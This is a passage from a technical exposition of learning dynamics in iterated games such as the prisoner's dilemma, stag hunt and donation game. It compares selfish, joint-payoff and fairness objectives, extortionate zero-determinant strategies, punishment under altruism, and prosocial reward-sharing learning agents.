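| Mutual defection | p_DD = 0; (R − P)p_DC ≤ (P − S)(1 − p_CC); (T − P)p_DC ≤ (P − S)(1 − p_CD) | p_DD = 0; p_DC ≤ 1 − p_CC; 2p_DC ≤ 1 − p_CD |

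The proof for mutual cooperation is short. Let X use a strategy with p_CC = 1, and let Y play anything at all. Over a long game, X must stop cooperating as often as it starts again, give or take one switch. Since p_CC = 1, X only stops after rounds in which it cooperated and Y defected. If v_CD, v_DC and v_DD are the long-run frequencies of the outcomes, with X's action first, then

(1 − p_CD)v_CD = p_DC v_DC + p_DD v_DD

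Y's payoff differs from R by

π_Y − R = (T − R)v_CD − (R − S)v_DC − (R − P)v_DD

Multiplying this by 1 − p_CD and substituting the first equation gives

(1 − p_CD)(π_Y − R) = [(T − R)p_DC − (R − S)(1 − p_CD)]v_DC + [(T − R)p_DD − (R − P)(1 − p_CD)]v_DD

Under the conditions in the table, neither bracket is positive, so Y cannot earn more than R. If the bracket before v_DD is positive, Y can earn more than R by always defecting. If the bracket before v_DC is positive, Y can do so by defecting only after mutual cooperation. The argument relies on p_CD < 1, which rules out one strategy that meets the inequalities but is not an equilibrium. This strategy is (1, 1, 0, 0), or "Repeat", which always repeats its own last move.

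A forgiving version of tit-for-tat, (1, 1/4, 1, 1/4), cooperates with probability 1/4 after a defection. In the running example, the conditions for mutual cooperation become 1 ≤ 3/2 and 1/4 ≤ 3/4. Both hold, so the strategy is an equilibrium. It would remain one if the probability of forgiving were raised to as much as 1/2. Above that, the co-player does better by defecting.

Win-stay, lose-shift, or (1, 0, 0, 1), only just passes, because p_DD and 1 − p_CD both equal 1. If Y always defects against it, X alternates between defecting and cooperating. Y then receives 0 and 2 in turn, averaging 1, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation, while X averages −½. Akin therefore reserves "good" for strategies that satisfy both inequalities strictly, which ensures that Y can earn R only if X does too.

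### Strategies that fix the other player's payoff

If X uses (1, 1/2, 1, 1/2), the most forgiving strategy that passes, Y loses 1 each time it cooperates but raises the probability that X cooperates in the next round by 1/2, which is worth 1 to Y. Y therefore earns 1 per round whatever it does, which makes X's strategy an equalizer. X's own payoff still depends on Y, and is 1 if Y always cooperates and −½ if Y always defects.

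*Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) gives an explicit formula for the prisoner's dilemma. To hold Y's payoff at a level r between P and R, X can use

p = (1, 1, 0, 0) − (u_Y − r)/W

Here u_Y = (R, T, S, P) lists Y's one-shot payoffs, r is subtracted from each of them, and W is the largest distance between r and any of the four. The formula works because X's switches from cooperation to defection must balance its switches back, as in Akin's proof. The long-run average of p − (1, 1, 0, 0) is therefore zero, so the average of u_Y − r is also zero, and Y's average payoff is r.

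In the running example, the formula gives (1, 1/2, 1, 1/2) for r = 1, (2/3, 0, 1, 1/3) for r = 1/2 and (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) for r = 0. These strategies meet the conditions for mutual cooperation, alternation and mutual defection respectively, with every inequality holding as an equality. The co-player therefore has no reason either to stay with the pattern or to leave it.

A selfish X cannot improve against an equalizer, because nothing it does changes its payoff. If all entries of X's strategy lie strictly between 0 and 1, equalizers are also the only strategies against which no small change raises X's payoff, π_X. When no small change raises π_X, the steps in the proof of Proposition 1 show that π_X is constant near X's strategy, and then that it is constant along the line from there to any other strategy. X therefore gets the same payoff from every strategy it could choose, so Y's strategy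 is an equalizer.

Two selfish learners can stop in the interior only if each is using an equalizer against the other. An equalizer's four response probabilities must satisfy two exact equations, which is unlikely to happen by chance, so selfish pairs will probably stop on the boundary instead.

### Where selfish pairs end up

McAvoy and colleagues simulated 100,000 pairs of selfish learners in the running example. Both players began with random memory-one strategies, drawn from a distribution that favours entries near 0 and 1. About 94% of the pairs ended in mutual defection, about 6% in mutual cooperation, and a handful in alternation. Pairs that began with both players always defecting never left mutual defection.

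A learner's early steps seem to matter more for this outcome than how common each kind of equilibrium is. Equilibria with defection are not more common. In the running example, the conditions for mutual cooperation hold for 11/24 of all strategies with p_CC = 1, and those for mutual defection hold for only 5/24 of all strategies with p_DD = 0. If Y reacts only to X's last move, cooperating raises X's payoff only if it raises the probability that Y cooperates in the next round by more than c/b = 1/2. When Y's two response probabilities are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, this happens one time in eight. Most learners therefore start by learning to defect. Once cooperation is rare, the entries that would reward it hardly affect anyone's payoff, so the players have little reason to raise them.

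With b = 5 and c = 1, the response only has to exceed 1/5, which happens in about a third of uniform draws. This fits the finding that two selfish learners need a substantial benefit-to-cost ratio to cooperate reliably.

Whether two selfish learners keep cooperating depends on their initial strategies, not only on how much they cooperate at first. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) compares two selfish learners who start as unconditional cooperators with two who start with tit-for-tat. Both pairs cooperate fully at first, but the unconditional cooperators end up defecting because each can defect without losing the other's cooperation. The tit-for-tat players keep their strategy and continue to cooperate.

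Selfish pairs do much better in other games. The table shows how often their outcomes were approximately efficient (close to the highest possible joint payoff) and how often they were approximately fair (close to equal payoffs).

| Game (R, S, T, P) | One-shot equilibria | Efficient | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (1, −1, 2, 0) | DD | 6% | > 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma (4, 0, 5, 3) | DD | 3% | > 99% |
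| Prisoner's dilemma (3, −1, 9, 0) | DD | 5% | > 99% |
| Stag hunt (5, 1, 4, 2) | CC, DD | 63% | > 99% |
| Stag hunt (4, 0, 3, 2) | CC, DD | 38% | > 99% |
| Snowdrift (3, 0, 4, −1) | CD, DC | 25% | 27% |
| Snowdrift (3, 0, 9, −1) | CD, DC | > 99% | 22% |
| Hero (1, 3, 2, 0) | CD, DC | > 99% | 32% |

Selfish pairs tend to move towards an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which may have a high or low joint payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, this equilibrium is mutual defection, which is fair only in that both players receive the same low payoff.

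In the stag hunt, the pair may settle on either cooperation or defection. Against a co-player who ignores the past, hunting the stag is the better choice in the first stag hunt if the co-player hunts it more than half the time, and in the second only if the co-player hunts it more than two thirds of the time. The success rate is correspondingly lower in the second game.

In the snowdrift and hero games, one player often ends up always cooperating and the other always defecting. The joint payoff is then the same as under alternation. In the snowdrift game with a large T, that payoff is the highest possible, so the outcome is efficient even though one player gets 9 and the other nothing. With T = 4, the same pattern yields a joint payoff of only 4 and is inefficient and unfair. Which player gets the better role depends on their starting strategies and on chance.

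Selfish learning can be inefficient even when neither player is tempted to defect. McAvoy and colleagues also tried a "harmony game" with payoffs (1, 2, 0.5, 0), in which cooperating is better whatever the other player does. More than 99% of selfish pairs settled on mutual cooperation and earned 1 each, although they could have averaged 1.25 each by taking turns defecting.

### Exploiting a selfish learner

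Since a selfish learner accepts any change that raises its own payoff, a co-player can lead it into an unequal outcome by making sure that each improvement benefits the co-player more. William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that do this in 2012. Their zero-determinant strategies force a linear relation between the two long-run payoffs. Equalizers are one kind. An extortionate strategy keeps its user's gain over mutual defection at a fixed multiple, greater than 1, of the other player's gain. (With a multiple of exactly 1, as for tit-for-tat, the payoffs are equal.)

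*Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (Mirani and McAvoy, 2021) gives an example for the running game that enforces π_X = 2π_Y. Its parameters yield the strategy (0.8, 0, 0.8, 0), so X cooperates with probability 0.8 if Y has just cooperated, and otherwise defects. Each time Y cooperates, Y loses 1 and gets back 1.6 on average, for a net gain of 0.6. X receives 2 and gives up 0.8 on average, for a net gain of 1.2. A selfish Y therefore does best to cooperate in every round, earning 0.6 per round while X earns 1.2. A competitive Y would always defect, leaving both players with nothing. Two extortioners playing each other also end up with nothing, because each can earn twice as much as the other only if both earn zero.

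A selfish Y still has to learn to cooperate. Press and Dyson conjectured that it would, and Chen and Zinger later proved a stronger result for prisoner's dilemmas with 2P < S + T < 2R, which include the running example. If X's fixed strategy makes the two payoffs rise together along a line, Y will reach its highest possible payoff by any path on which it keeps raising its own payoff until it reaches a local optimum. Mirani and McAvoy show that this guarantee fails for games outside that range. It also fails within the range if X uses a memory-one strategy that is not zero-determinant. In both cases, a selfish learner can get stuck at a local optimum that is worse for it than its best response, although noise makes this less of a problem.

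X can exploit a selfish learner without a fixed extortionate strategy. In an example by McAvoy and colleagues, X also starts from a random strategy but learns with an extortionate aim. While X earns at least twice as much as Y, it tries to raise the joint payoff. Otherwise it tries to "minimize" the difference π_X − 2π_Y, which presumably means its absolute size, since X would otherwise fall further and further behind its target. In the running example, X averaged 1.1788 over 100,000 runs and its selfish co-player averaged 0.5894. These averages are close to 1.2 and 0.6, the highest payoffs the game allows at a two-to-one ratio.

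X exploits Y in that it takes two thirds of the total. But by its own selfish objective, Y does far better with this extortioner than with another selfish learner, against which it would have about a 6% chance of earning 1 and would otherwise earn almost nothing.

### Selfish learning with changing partners

In all these simulations, each learner keeps the same partner. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin examined what happens when selfish learners change partners. They divided 1,000 players into groups and paired them at random within their group before every learning step. Each pair played a repeated game of 10,000 rounds on average. Each player then adjusted their strategy slightly in the direction that would raise their own payoff fastest against that partner, and carried the new strategy into the next encounter. Players in groups of two always had the same partner, while players in a single group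 of 1,000 rarely met the same partner twice in a row.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (3, 0, 5, 1), fixed pairs ended with an average payoff slightly above 1, so most of them defected. In the single large group, the average payoff fell at first but then climbed to 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. The players in this group were just as selfish and short-sighted as those in fixed pairs. They did similarly well when they tried random nearby strategies instead of following the gradient.

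To see why, the researchers followed a simpler version of the model, in which players react only to their partner's last move. Most players start by learning to defect, as they do in fixed pairs. But a few remain close to tit-for-tat, which gives the defectors they meet a reason to cooperate more. Once defection is widespread, the players near tit-for-tat gain from cooperating and forgiving more, which gives others a stronger reason to cooperate. In the end, most players return cooperation and forgive some defections, but not so many that defecting pays. In a fixed pair where neither player rewards cooperation, the players have no one else to learn from.

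The recovery therefore needs some variety at the start, because changing partners does not help if everyone begins by always defecting. Groups only slightly larger than two may also not reach the best outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (3, −1, 9, 0), most fixed pairs defected, larger groups learned to cooperate, and still larger ones learned to alternate and earned the maximum average of 4. In prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts where alternation is worse than mutual defection, neither fixed pairs nor groups with changing partners reliably reached the maximum.

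In the hero game, with payoffs (1, 3, 2, 0), players did worse when they changed partners. Fixed pairs quickly came close to the highest average payoff because one player settled into cooperating and the other into defecting. This division of roles is hard to maintain when partners change, since two players who have learned the same role can meet. Two cooperators then get 1 each, and two defectors get nothing.

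## The joint-payoff objective

An efficiency-minded learner maximises π_X + π_Y, so it behaves like a selfish player in a game with the one-shot payoffs

u_X + u_Y = (2R, S + T, S + T, 2P)

for the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD. In the running example, these are (2, 1, 1, 0).

The two middle entries are equal, so when only one player cooperates, the learner does not care which one it is. With v_CC, v_CD, v_DC and v_DD as the long-run frequencies of the outcomes, the joint payoff is

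π_X + π_Y = 2R·v_CC + (S + T)(v_CD + v_DC) + 2P·v_DD

The joint payoff is a weighted average of 2R, S + T and 2P. If 2R is the largest of the three, the best pattern is mutual cooperation in every round. If S + T is the largest, any pattern in which exactly one player cooperates per round is optimal, whether or not the players take turns.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (3, −1, 9, 0), an efficiency-minded X does best by doing the opposite of Y. If Y always defects, X cooperates in every round and gets −1 while Y gets 9. If Y always cooperates, X defects in every round and gets 9 while Y gets −1. An efficiency-minded learner is therefore not always generous. It also has no reason to move from either outcome towards the equal split at (4, 4), because the joint payoff there is the same.

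Two efficiency-minded players have identical transformed payoffs, so they never disagree about which outcome is better. They can still fail to reach the best one, because each changes its strategy alone.

### Leaving mutual defection

McAvoy and colleagues work out where an efficiency-minded X stops revising its strategy in a symmetric game with R > P. According to their Proposition 3, X cannot improve on mutual cooperation if R ≥ (S + T)/2, because mutual cooperation then maximizes the joint payoff. If R < (S + T)/2, alternation maximizes it, and X cannot improve on that. At mutual defection, X can always improve if (S + T)/2 > P. Otherwise, there are strategies of Y against which X cannot improve.

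To see why, suppose that X raises p_DD from 0 to a small positive number, so that it occasionally cooperates after mutual defection. This leads to CD, or to CC if Y also cooperates. If S + T and 2R are both greater than 2P, every outcome that can follow has a joint payoff of at least 2P, and some have more, so the average rises whatever Y does in response. If S + T is at most 2P and Y always defects, the only possible outcomes are CD and DD, and no mixture of these has a joint payoff above 2P.

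In the donation game, S + T = b − c is positive and P is zero, so mutual defection is not a rest point if at least one player is efficiency-minded. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (R, S, T, P) = (4, 0, 5, 3), S + T is 5 and 2P is 6, so two efficiency-minded players who always defect will keep defecting, although both would prefer the joint payoff of 8 from mutual cooperation.

X can escape mutual defection in this game if Y responds to cooperation. Suppose Y copies X's last move, and X keeps cooperating once it has started (p_CC = p_CD = 1). When X first cooperates, the joint payoff falls from 6 to 5 for one round and then rises to 8 in every later round, so X will accept an increase in p_DD.

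Y can use an equalizer strategy to leave a selfish learner with no way to improve its payoff, but cannot do the same to an efficiency-minded learner. To keep the joint payoff constant whatever X does, Y would need a strategy with λ(q_CD − q_DC) = 1, where the first letter is Y's own last action. This is impossible because the difference between two probabilities is at most 1 and λ is below 1. An efficiency-minded learner can therefore always raise the joint payoff with a small change to its strategy, as long as all the entries of that strategy lie strictly between 0 and 1.

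### Two stag hunts

Only some stag hunts satisfy the condition for leaving mutual defection. The table compares the two stag hunts from the previous section.

| | Stag hunt (5, 1, 4, 2) | Stag hunt (4, 0, 3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed payoffs (CC, CD, DC, DD) | (10, 5, 5, 4) | (8, 3, 3, 4) |
| Joint payoff if both always defect | 4 | 4 |
| Joint payoff if X then cooperates one time in ten | 4.09 | 3.91 |
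| Selfish X hunts the stag if Y does so with probability above | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Efficiency-minded X hunts the stag if Y does so with probability above | 0 (always hunts) | 1/6 |

The third row covers the case where Y keeps defecting, so X cooperates alone in one round out of eleven. With payoffs (5, 1, 4, 2), X loses 1 and Y gains 2 in each of these rounds, so X accepts the change. With payoffs (4, 0, 3, 2), X loses 2 and Y gains only 1, so X rejects it.

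The last two rows apply to a single round, or to a Y who ignores the past. In the stag hunt with payoffs (5, 1, 4, 2), an efficiency-minded X cooperates whatever Y does. If X cooperates unconditionally, a selfish Y does best to cooperate too, since it gets 5 instead of 4. With payoffs (4, 0, 3, 2), mutual defection remains an equilibrium, but X needs much less confidence that Y will cooperate than a selfish X would before it cooperates itself.

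A different way of caring about others can remove this remaining equilibrium. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) compares altruists with "moralists", who give some weight to what they would earn if the other player acted as they do. Suppose a moralist gives this hypothetical payoff weight μ and its actual payoff weight 1 − μ. In the stag hunt with payoffs (4, 0, 3, 2), cooperating against a defector is worth 4μ to it and defecting is worth 2. It cooperates if μ is above 1/2, even though this lowers the joint payoff while the other player defects.

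### Reward sharing between learning agents

Researchers have also given joint-payoff objectives to artificial agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied agents that learn by trial and error and treat the other agent as part of their environment. They weighted an agent's own reward by 1 − α and its partner's by α, and compared selfish agents (α = 0) with agents that weighted both rewards equally (α = 1/2).

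Their theoretical model assumes that each player holds a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt the stag, chooses the best reply to that belief, and updates it after seeing what the partner did. Past play affects players' actions only through these beliefs. If both players' beliefs start above the threshold for hunting, they hunt, become more confident and keep hunting together. If both start below it, they settle on the safe option. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either player's α enlarges the set of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. If one player's α is high enough, joint hunting is the only stable outcome.

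In the simplest experiment, joint hunting paid 2 to each agent and the safe option paid 1 whatever the partner did, while the payoff for hunting alone varied. If hunting alone pays −3, a selfish agent hunts only if it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is above 0.8. For an agent that weights both rewards equally, the threshold is 0.4. Making one agent prosocial helped pairs reach joint hunting almost as much as making both prosocial, but it did not guarantee success. A possible reason is that the safe option remains an equilibrium even for two agents that maximise the joint reward. This follows from Proposition 3, because hunting alone pays less than 1 in all these games, so S + T is below 2P.

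One prosocial agent can be enough because both players rank the two equilibria in the same order. Once one player reliably hunts, the other gains by hunting too. The prosocial agent can therefore get a higher reward itself than if it had been selfish.

The benefit was less reliable in groups of five. Making one agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt when the other four were linked only to that agent, but had little influence when every agent was linked to every other. In a "weak-link" game, each player chose an effort level, and their payoff depended on the lowest effort in the group and fell as their own effort rose. Coordination remained poor even when all five agents were prosocial. If all five make the same effort, one who tries harder lowers their own payoff without raising anyone else's, so sharing rewards gives no one a reason to increase their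 effort first.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained agents to play small video games from raw pixels. In Harvest, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave 2 points to both agents. Making one agent prosocial improved results, because once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait. In another game, a stag moved towards the nearest agent, and an agent that touched it alone lost points. Making only one agent prosocial had little effect in this game. The agents rarely reached the stag together while exploring at random, so even a prosocial agent learned to avoid it.

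These results depend on a partner that can learn and prefers to cooperate with a cooperator. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that an agent does better by being selfish if its partner does not adapt enough, and that the partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma.

### Exploitation by a selfish learner

The donation game is a dilemma of this kind. Each act of cooperation adds b − c to the joint payoff, no matter who performs it. If x and y are the shares of rounds in which X and Y cooperate, then

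π_X + π_Y = (b − c)(x + y)

An efficiency-minded X therefore tries to maximise the total amount of cooperation. Suppose that Y cooperates with probability q_C after X has cooperated and with probability q_D after X has defected. In a long game without discounting, y = q_D + (q_C − q_D)x, and so

x + y = q_D + (1 + q_C − q_D)x

The joint payoff increases with x unless Y always does the opposite of X's last move. X therefore does best by cooperating in every round, whether or not Y cooperates in return.

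The same reasoning explains why X gives a selfish Y little incentive to cooperate. If X also responds only to the last move, Y gains by cooperating only if this raises X's probability of cooperating next by more than c/b = 1/2, compared with defecting. But X accepts increases in its probability of cooperating after either move, since both add to the total payoff. As the two probabilities approach 1, the difference between them disappears, and Y no longer has a reason to cooperate. Some pairs avoid this because Y learns early on to cooperate. Once Y never defects, X's probability of cooperating after a defection no longer affects the payoffs, so X stops raising it.

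If both players in the running example start out always defecting and change one entry at a time, X ends up cooperating in every round and Y never cooperates. X raises p_DD and, once it has begun to cooperate, p_CD. The entries p_CC and p_DC apply only after Y has cooperated, so they don't affect the joint payoff while Y defects, and X leaves them at 0. X would therefore defect after any round in which Y cooperated. Y keeps defecting because cooperating would immediately lower Y's payoff by 1 and could only reduce X's later cooperation.

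McAvoy and colleagues simulated the same match-up from 100,000 random pairs of starting strategies, with b = 2 and c = 1. The efficiency-minded learner tended to become an unconditional cooperator, and in most runs the selfish learner exploited it.

Under full exploitation, X earns −1 per round, the lowest payoff in the game, and Y earns 2. By X's objective, this is still better than mutual defection, because the joint payoff is 1 instead of 0. It also exceeds the joint payoff of two selfish learners, which averages only about 0.12 because so few pairs cooperate. Against a Y who always defects, X cannot raise the joint payoff above 1, so it has no reason to change its strategy.

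X could try to teach Y to cooperate by withholding its own cooperation. Each refusal lowers the joint payoff by 1, so it would be worthwhile if it led Y to cooperate more than once in return. Local search is too short-sighted to find this strategy. A concern for equal payoffs would give X a more immediate reason to refuse, since exploitation creates a payoff gap of 3.

### Cooperation under threat

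Players can also sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defection. A standard example is "grim trigger", which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Suppose that both players use it in the donation game and that both have weights (1, θ). If they keep cooperating, each values the result at (1 + θ)(b − c) per round. A player that defects gets b while the other loses c, which it values at b − θc, and from then on both get nothing. Cooperating is at least as good if

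(1 + θ)(b − c) ≥ (1 − λ)(b − θc)

which rearranges to

λ ≥ (c − θb)/(b − θc)

λ can stand for either the chance of another round or patience, meaning the weight that players give to the next round relative to the current one. With b = 2 and c = 1, the required λ falls from 0.5 at θ = 0 to 0.29 at θ = 0.25, and reaches zero at θ = 1/2. Concern for the other player makes defecting less attractive, so a weaker threat can prevent it.

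For the threat to be credible, the players must also be willing to carry it out. In the donation game, they are willing as long as θ is at most c/b. Above c/b they are not, but cooperation is then dominant and needs no threat.

This holds only if R + P = S + T. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator, (T − R)/(R − S), differs from the threshold for cooperating with a defector, (P − S)/(T − P). If R + P is greater than S + T, the first threshold is lower, so by the time θ is high enough that players would not carry out the threat, they cooperate without it. Alger and Weibull assume this ordering in their working paper and conclude that altruists can sustain cooperation with less patience than selfish players. If R + P is smaller than S + T, players with θ between the two thresholds still need a threat to cooperate but will not carry out this particular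 threat.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (3, 0, 5, 1) belongs to the last group. The table gives the lowest λ at which grim trigger sustains cooperation.

| θ | Donation game (1, −1, 2, 0) | Prisoner's dilemma (3, 0, 5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | Threat not credible |
| 0.6 | No threat needed | Threat not credible |
| 0.8 | No threat needed | No threat needed |

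At θ = 0.4, a player in the game with payoffs (3, 0, 5, 1) values mutual defection at 1.4 and cooperating alone at 2. It would rather let a defector exploit it than defect in return, so its threat to defect forever is not credible.

The players could instead threaten that anyone who defects must cooperate from then on while the other player defects. At θ = 0.4, neither would want to deviate from this punishment, because the offender values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1.4, while the other player values defecting at 5 and cooperating at 4.2. Defecting once brings the offender 5 instead of 4.2, followed by 2 instead of 4.2 in every later round, so the threat works if λ is at least 0.27. Selfish players using grim trigger need a λ of at least 0.5. Moderate altruism thus still allows cooperation in this game, even though it rules out punishment by mutual defection.

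### When altruism makes punishment milder

In games with more than two actions, altruism can weaken a punishment gradually instead of making it impossible. Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruists have difficulty enforcing agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish betrayals.

Their example, which Alger and Weibull rework, is a sharing game in which each player owns one good, keeps a share of it and gives the rest to the other player. If X keeps the share x and Y keeps the share y, X's material payoff is [x(1 − y)]^γ, with γ between 0 and 1/2, so X needs some of both goods. The best symmetric outcome is for both to keep half. In a single round, however, players with weights (1, θ) each keep 1/(1 + θ), capped at 99% in the numerical example. To sustain equal sharing, the players threaten to return to this one-round equilibrium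 forever if someone keeps too much. The results below are for γ = 1/4.

| θ | Share kept during punishment | Material payoff during punishment | Lowest λ that sustains equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 0 |

Equal sharing gives each player a payoff of 0.71. If cooperation breaks down, selfish players lose more than half of this, but players with θ = 0.25 lose only about a tenth because they still share a fifth of their goods. They are also less tempted to cheat, but the punishment weakens faster than the temptation, so the required λ rises towards 0.4 as θ approaches 1. At exactly θ = 1, the temptation disappears and the players need no threat to cooperate.

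The donation game gives the opposite result because it has only two actions. As long as θ is below c/b, altruism reduces the temptation to defect, while punishment still gives both players zero. Whether altruism helps thus depends on how much it reduces the gain from cheating compared with how much it improves the outcome players use as punishment.

Povey (2011), in *The socially optimal level of altruism*, separates three effects of altruism in a model where players move one after another. Each player has one chance to gain an amount g between 0 and 1 by imposing a loss of 1 on someone else. Povey compares this to throwing an empty bottle into a neighbour's garden instead of walking to the bin. The best outcome is for nobody to throw bottles, and the players can threaten to aim all future bottles at anyone who does.

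If all values of g are equally likely and players punish only when they want to, meaning when g is greater than θ, the threat deters everyone if

λ/(1 − λ) · ∫ (1 − θg) dg ≥ 1 − θ, with the integral running from g = θ to g = 1

The right-hand side is the largest temptation to do harm, and it shrinks as θ rises (the temptation effect). The lower limit of the integral rises with θ because altruists pass up more opportunities to punish (the willingness effect). The term 1 − θg measures how bad the offender finds each punishment. It also falls as θ rises, because the offender gives some weight to the punisher's gain (the severity effect).

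The integral equals (1 − θ)²(2 + θ)/2. Near θ = 1, the punishment therefore shrinks in proportion to (1 − θ)², but the temptation only in proportion to 1 − θ. The required λ rises from 0.5 for selfish players to 0.62 at θ = 0.5 and 0.87 at θ = 0.9.

Harsher punishments are possible if players who fail to punish are punished themselves. Some altruism then helps, and the best level is θ ≈ 0.42, at which players can sustain the best outcome with λ as low as 0.42. Povey proves that the best level lies strictly between 0 and 1 for any continuous distribution of gains. However patient the players are, they cannot sustain the best outcome when θ is below 1 but close enough to it. Povey (2014) asks in a later survey, *The Limits to Altruism*, whether people's imperfect altruism might be useful to society for this reason.

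## The fairness objective: shrinking the payoff difference

An efficiency-minded X tolerates earning −1 per round while a selfish Y earns 2, because it ignores how the players divide the total. A fairness-minded X considers only the division. It maximises

V_F = −|π_X − π_Y|

which is zero when both players earn the same and negative otherwise.

In a symmetric game with two actions, the payoff difference depends only on how often each player cooperates. Rounds in which both players do the same thing add nothing to it, and a round in which only one of them cooperates shifts it by T − S in one direction or the other. If x and y are the long-run shares of rounds in which X and Y cooperate, then

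π_X − π_Y = (T − S)(y − x)

In the running example, the payoff difference is 3(y − x), so X equalizes the payoffs by cooperating as often as Y does. The payoffs R and P do not appear in the formula, and T and S only set its scale. If Y's strategy is the same, a fairness-minded X therefore accepts the same changes in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, a snowdrift game and a hero game.

### Behind, ahead and level

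The absolute value makes X's payoff weights depend on who is earning more. If X is behind, V_F equals π_X − π_Y, so its weights are (1, −1), like those of a competitive learner. If X is ahead, V_F equals π_Y − π_X and the weights become (−1, 1), so X accepts a lower payoff for itself, or a higher one for Y, when this narrows its lead.

Plotted against X's lead, the objective rises with slope 1 to a peak at zero, then falls with slope −1. A change that takes X from one side of the peak to the other is an improvement only if it shrinks the gap. If X is 0.2 behind, it would accept a change that put it 0.1 ahead but not one that put it 0.3 ahead, whereas a competitive X would accept both.

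The two objectives lead to different replies against most strategies. The table shows the best replies in the running example with λ = 0.999.

| Y's strategy | Competitive X | Payoffs (X, Y) | Fairness-minded X | Payoffs (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always defects | (2, −1) | Always cooperates | (1, 1) |
| Cooperates half the time, whatever X does | Always defects | (1, −½) | Cooperates half the time | (½, ½) |
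| Tit-for-tat | Always defects | (0.002, −0.001) | Always cooperates | (1, 1) |
| Always defects | Always defects | (0, 0) | Always defects | (0, 0) |

If X ever defects against tit-for-tat, it ends up slightly ahead, so only full cooperation brings the gap to exactly zero.

### Equality by copying

A fairness-minded X can reduce the payoff difference to zero against any strategy of Y by copying that strategy. If both players use the same strategy q, the outcomes CD and DC are equally likely in the first round, each with probability q₀(1 − q₀). Because the players' strategies are identical, the two outcomes remain equally likely in every later round, so the expected payoffs are equal. By contrast, the most a selfish X can earn depends on Y's strategy.

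Copying equalises the players' expected payoffs, but their payoffs in a particular game can still differ. Suppose both players toss a coin to choose their first action and then repeat that action forever. Each expects ½ per round, but in half of such games one player exploits the other in every round.

X must know Y's strategy to copy it. Tit-for-tat equalises payoffs without this knowledge by copying Y's actions. Over n rounds, X cooperates once in the opening round and once for each time Y cooperated in the first n − 1 rounds. X therefore cooperates either as often as Y or once more, so its total payoff is at most T − S below Y's. In the running example, this limit is 3 points, however long the game lasts. Without discounting, the average gap per round shrinks to zero as the game continues.

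With discounting, the opening move keeps some weight. X's share of cooperation is x = (1 − λ) + λy, so

π_X − π_Y = −(T − S)(1 − λ)(1 − y)

X is never ahead, and it is furthest behind if Y always defects. In the running example, the largest gap is 0.003 with λ = 0.999, but 0.6 with λ = 0.8, where games last only five rounds on average.

### Where a fairness-minded learner stops

McAvoy and colleagues prove that if all entries of X's strategy lie strictly between 0 and 1, a fairness-minded X stops revising it only when payoffs are equal. Suppose X earns less than Y. Payoffs change continuously with X's strategy, so X still earns less after a small enough change, and its objective is the linear one with weights (1, −1). X's current value under this objective is negative, but copying Y would give zero. X's strategy is therefore not a best response, and by Proposition 1 some small change improves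 it. If the change is small enough, it shrinks the gap without putting X ahead. If X earns more than Y, the same argument works with weights (−1, 1).

Conversely, X always stops changing its strategy when payoffs are equal, because the difference cannot fall below zero. It accepts only strict improvements, so it does not switch to another strategy that also gives equal payoffs. X keeps its strategy until a change in Y's strategy makes the payoffs unequal again.

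On the boundary, X can get stuck while payoffs are unequal. In the running example without discounting, suppose that X always cooperates and Y uses (1; 0.9, 0, 0.45, 0). Y then cooperates in about 82% of rounds, which gives X about 0.64 and Y about 1.18. If X defects once, it immediately gains 3 points on Y. But Y never cooperates right after X defects, and on average X loses more than one later act of cooperation by Y, each of which puts X another 3 points behind. Every small change to X's strategy that affects payoffs therefore widens the gap, although X could close it by copying Y. This does not last if Y is selfish, because Y gains by cooperating less with an unconditional cooperator, and its threat to withdraw cooperation then no longer keeps X from defecting.

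### Levelling down

Mutual cooperation, alternation and mutual defection all give a payoff difference of zero, so a fairness-minded X has no reason to prefer one to another. If both players always defect, X keeps defecting, because cooperating occasionally would at best leave the difference at zero.

How fairness affects efficiency depends on which player is earning more. When X is behind, it can close the gap by withholding cooperation. Each time it does so in the running example, X saves 1 and Y gets 2 less, so the gap shrinks by 3 and the joint payoff falls by 1. When X is ahead, it closes the gap by cooperating more, which raises the joint payoff.

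X may even lower both payoffs. Suppose Y uses the extortionate strategy from the earlier example, so that Y always earns twice as much as X. If X cooperates in a share x of rounds regardless of Y's moves, X earns 0.6x per round and Y earns 1.2x. The gap is 0.6x, so X can close it only by reducing x to zero. If X starts from full cooperation, doing so lowers X's payoff by 0.6 per round and Y's by 1.2, leaving both with zero.

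McAvoy and colleagues paired a learner whose only objective is fairness with a selfish learner in the running example, starting from 100,000 random pairs of strategies. The final payoffs were equal, but in many runs the players still defected frequently. The fairness-minded learner avoided the exploitation that an efficiency-minded learner faces, but both players earned low payoffs.

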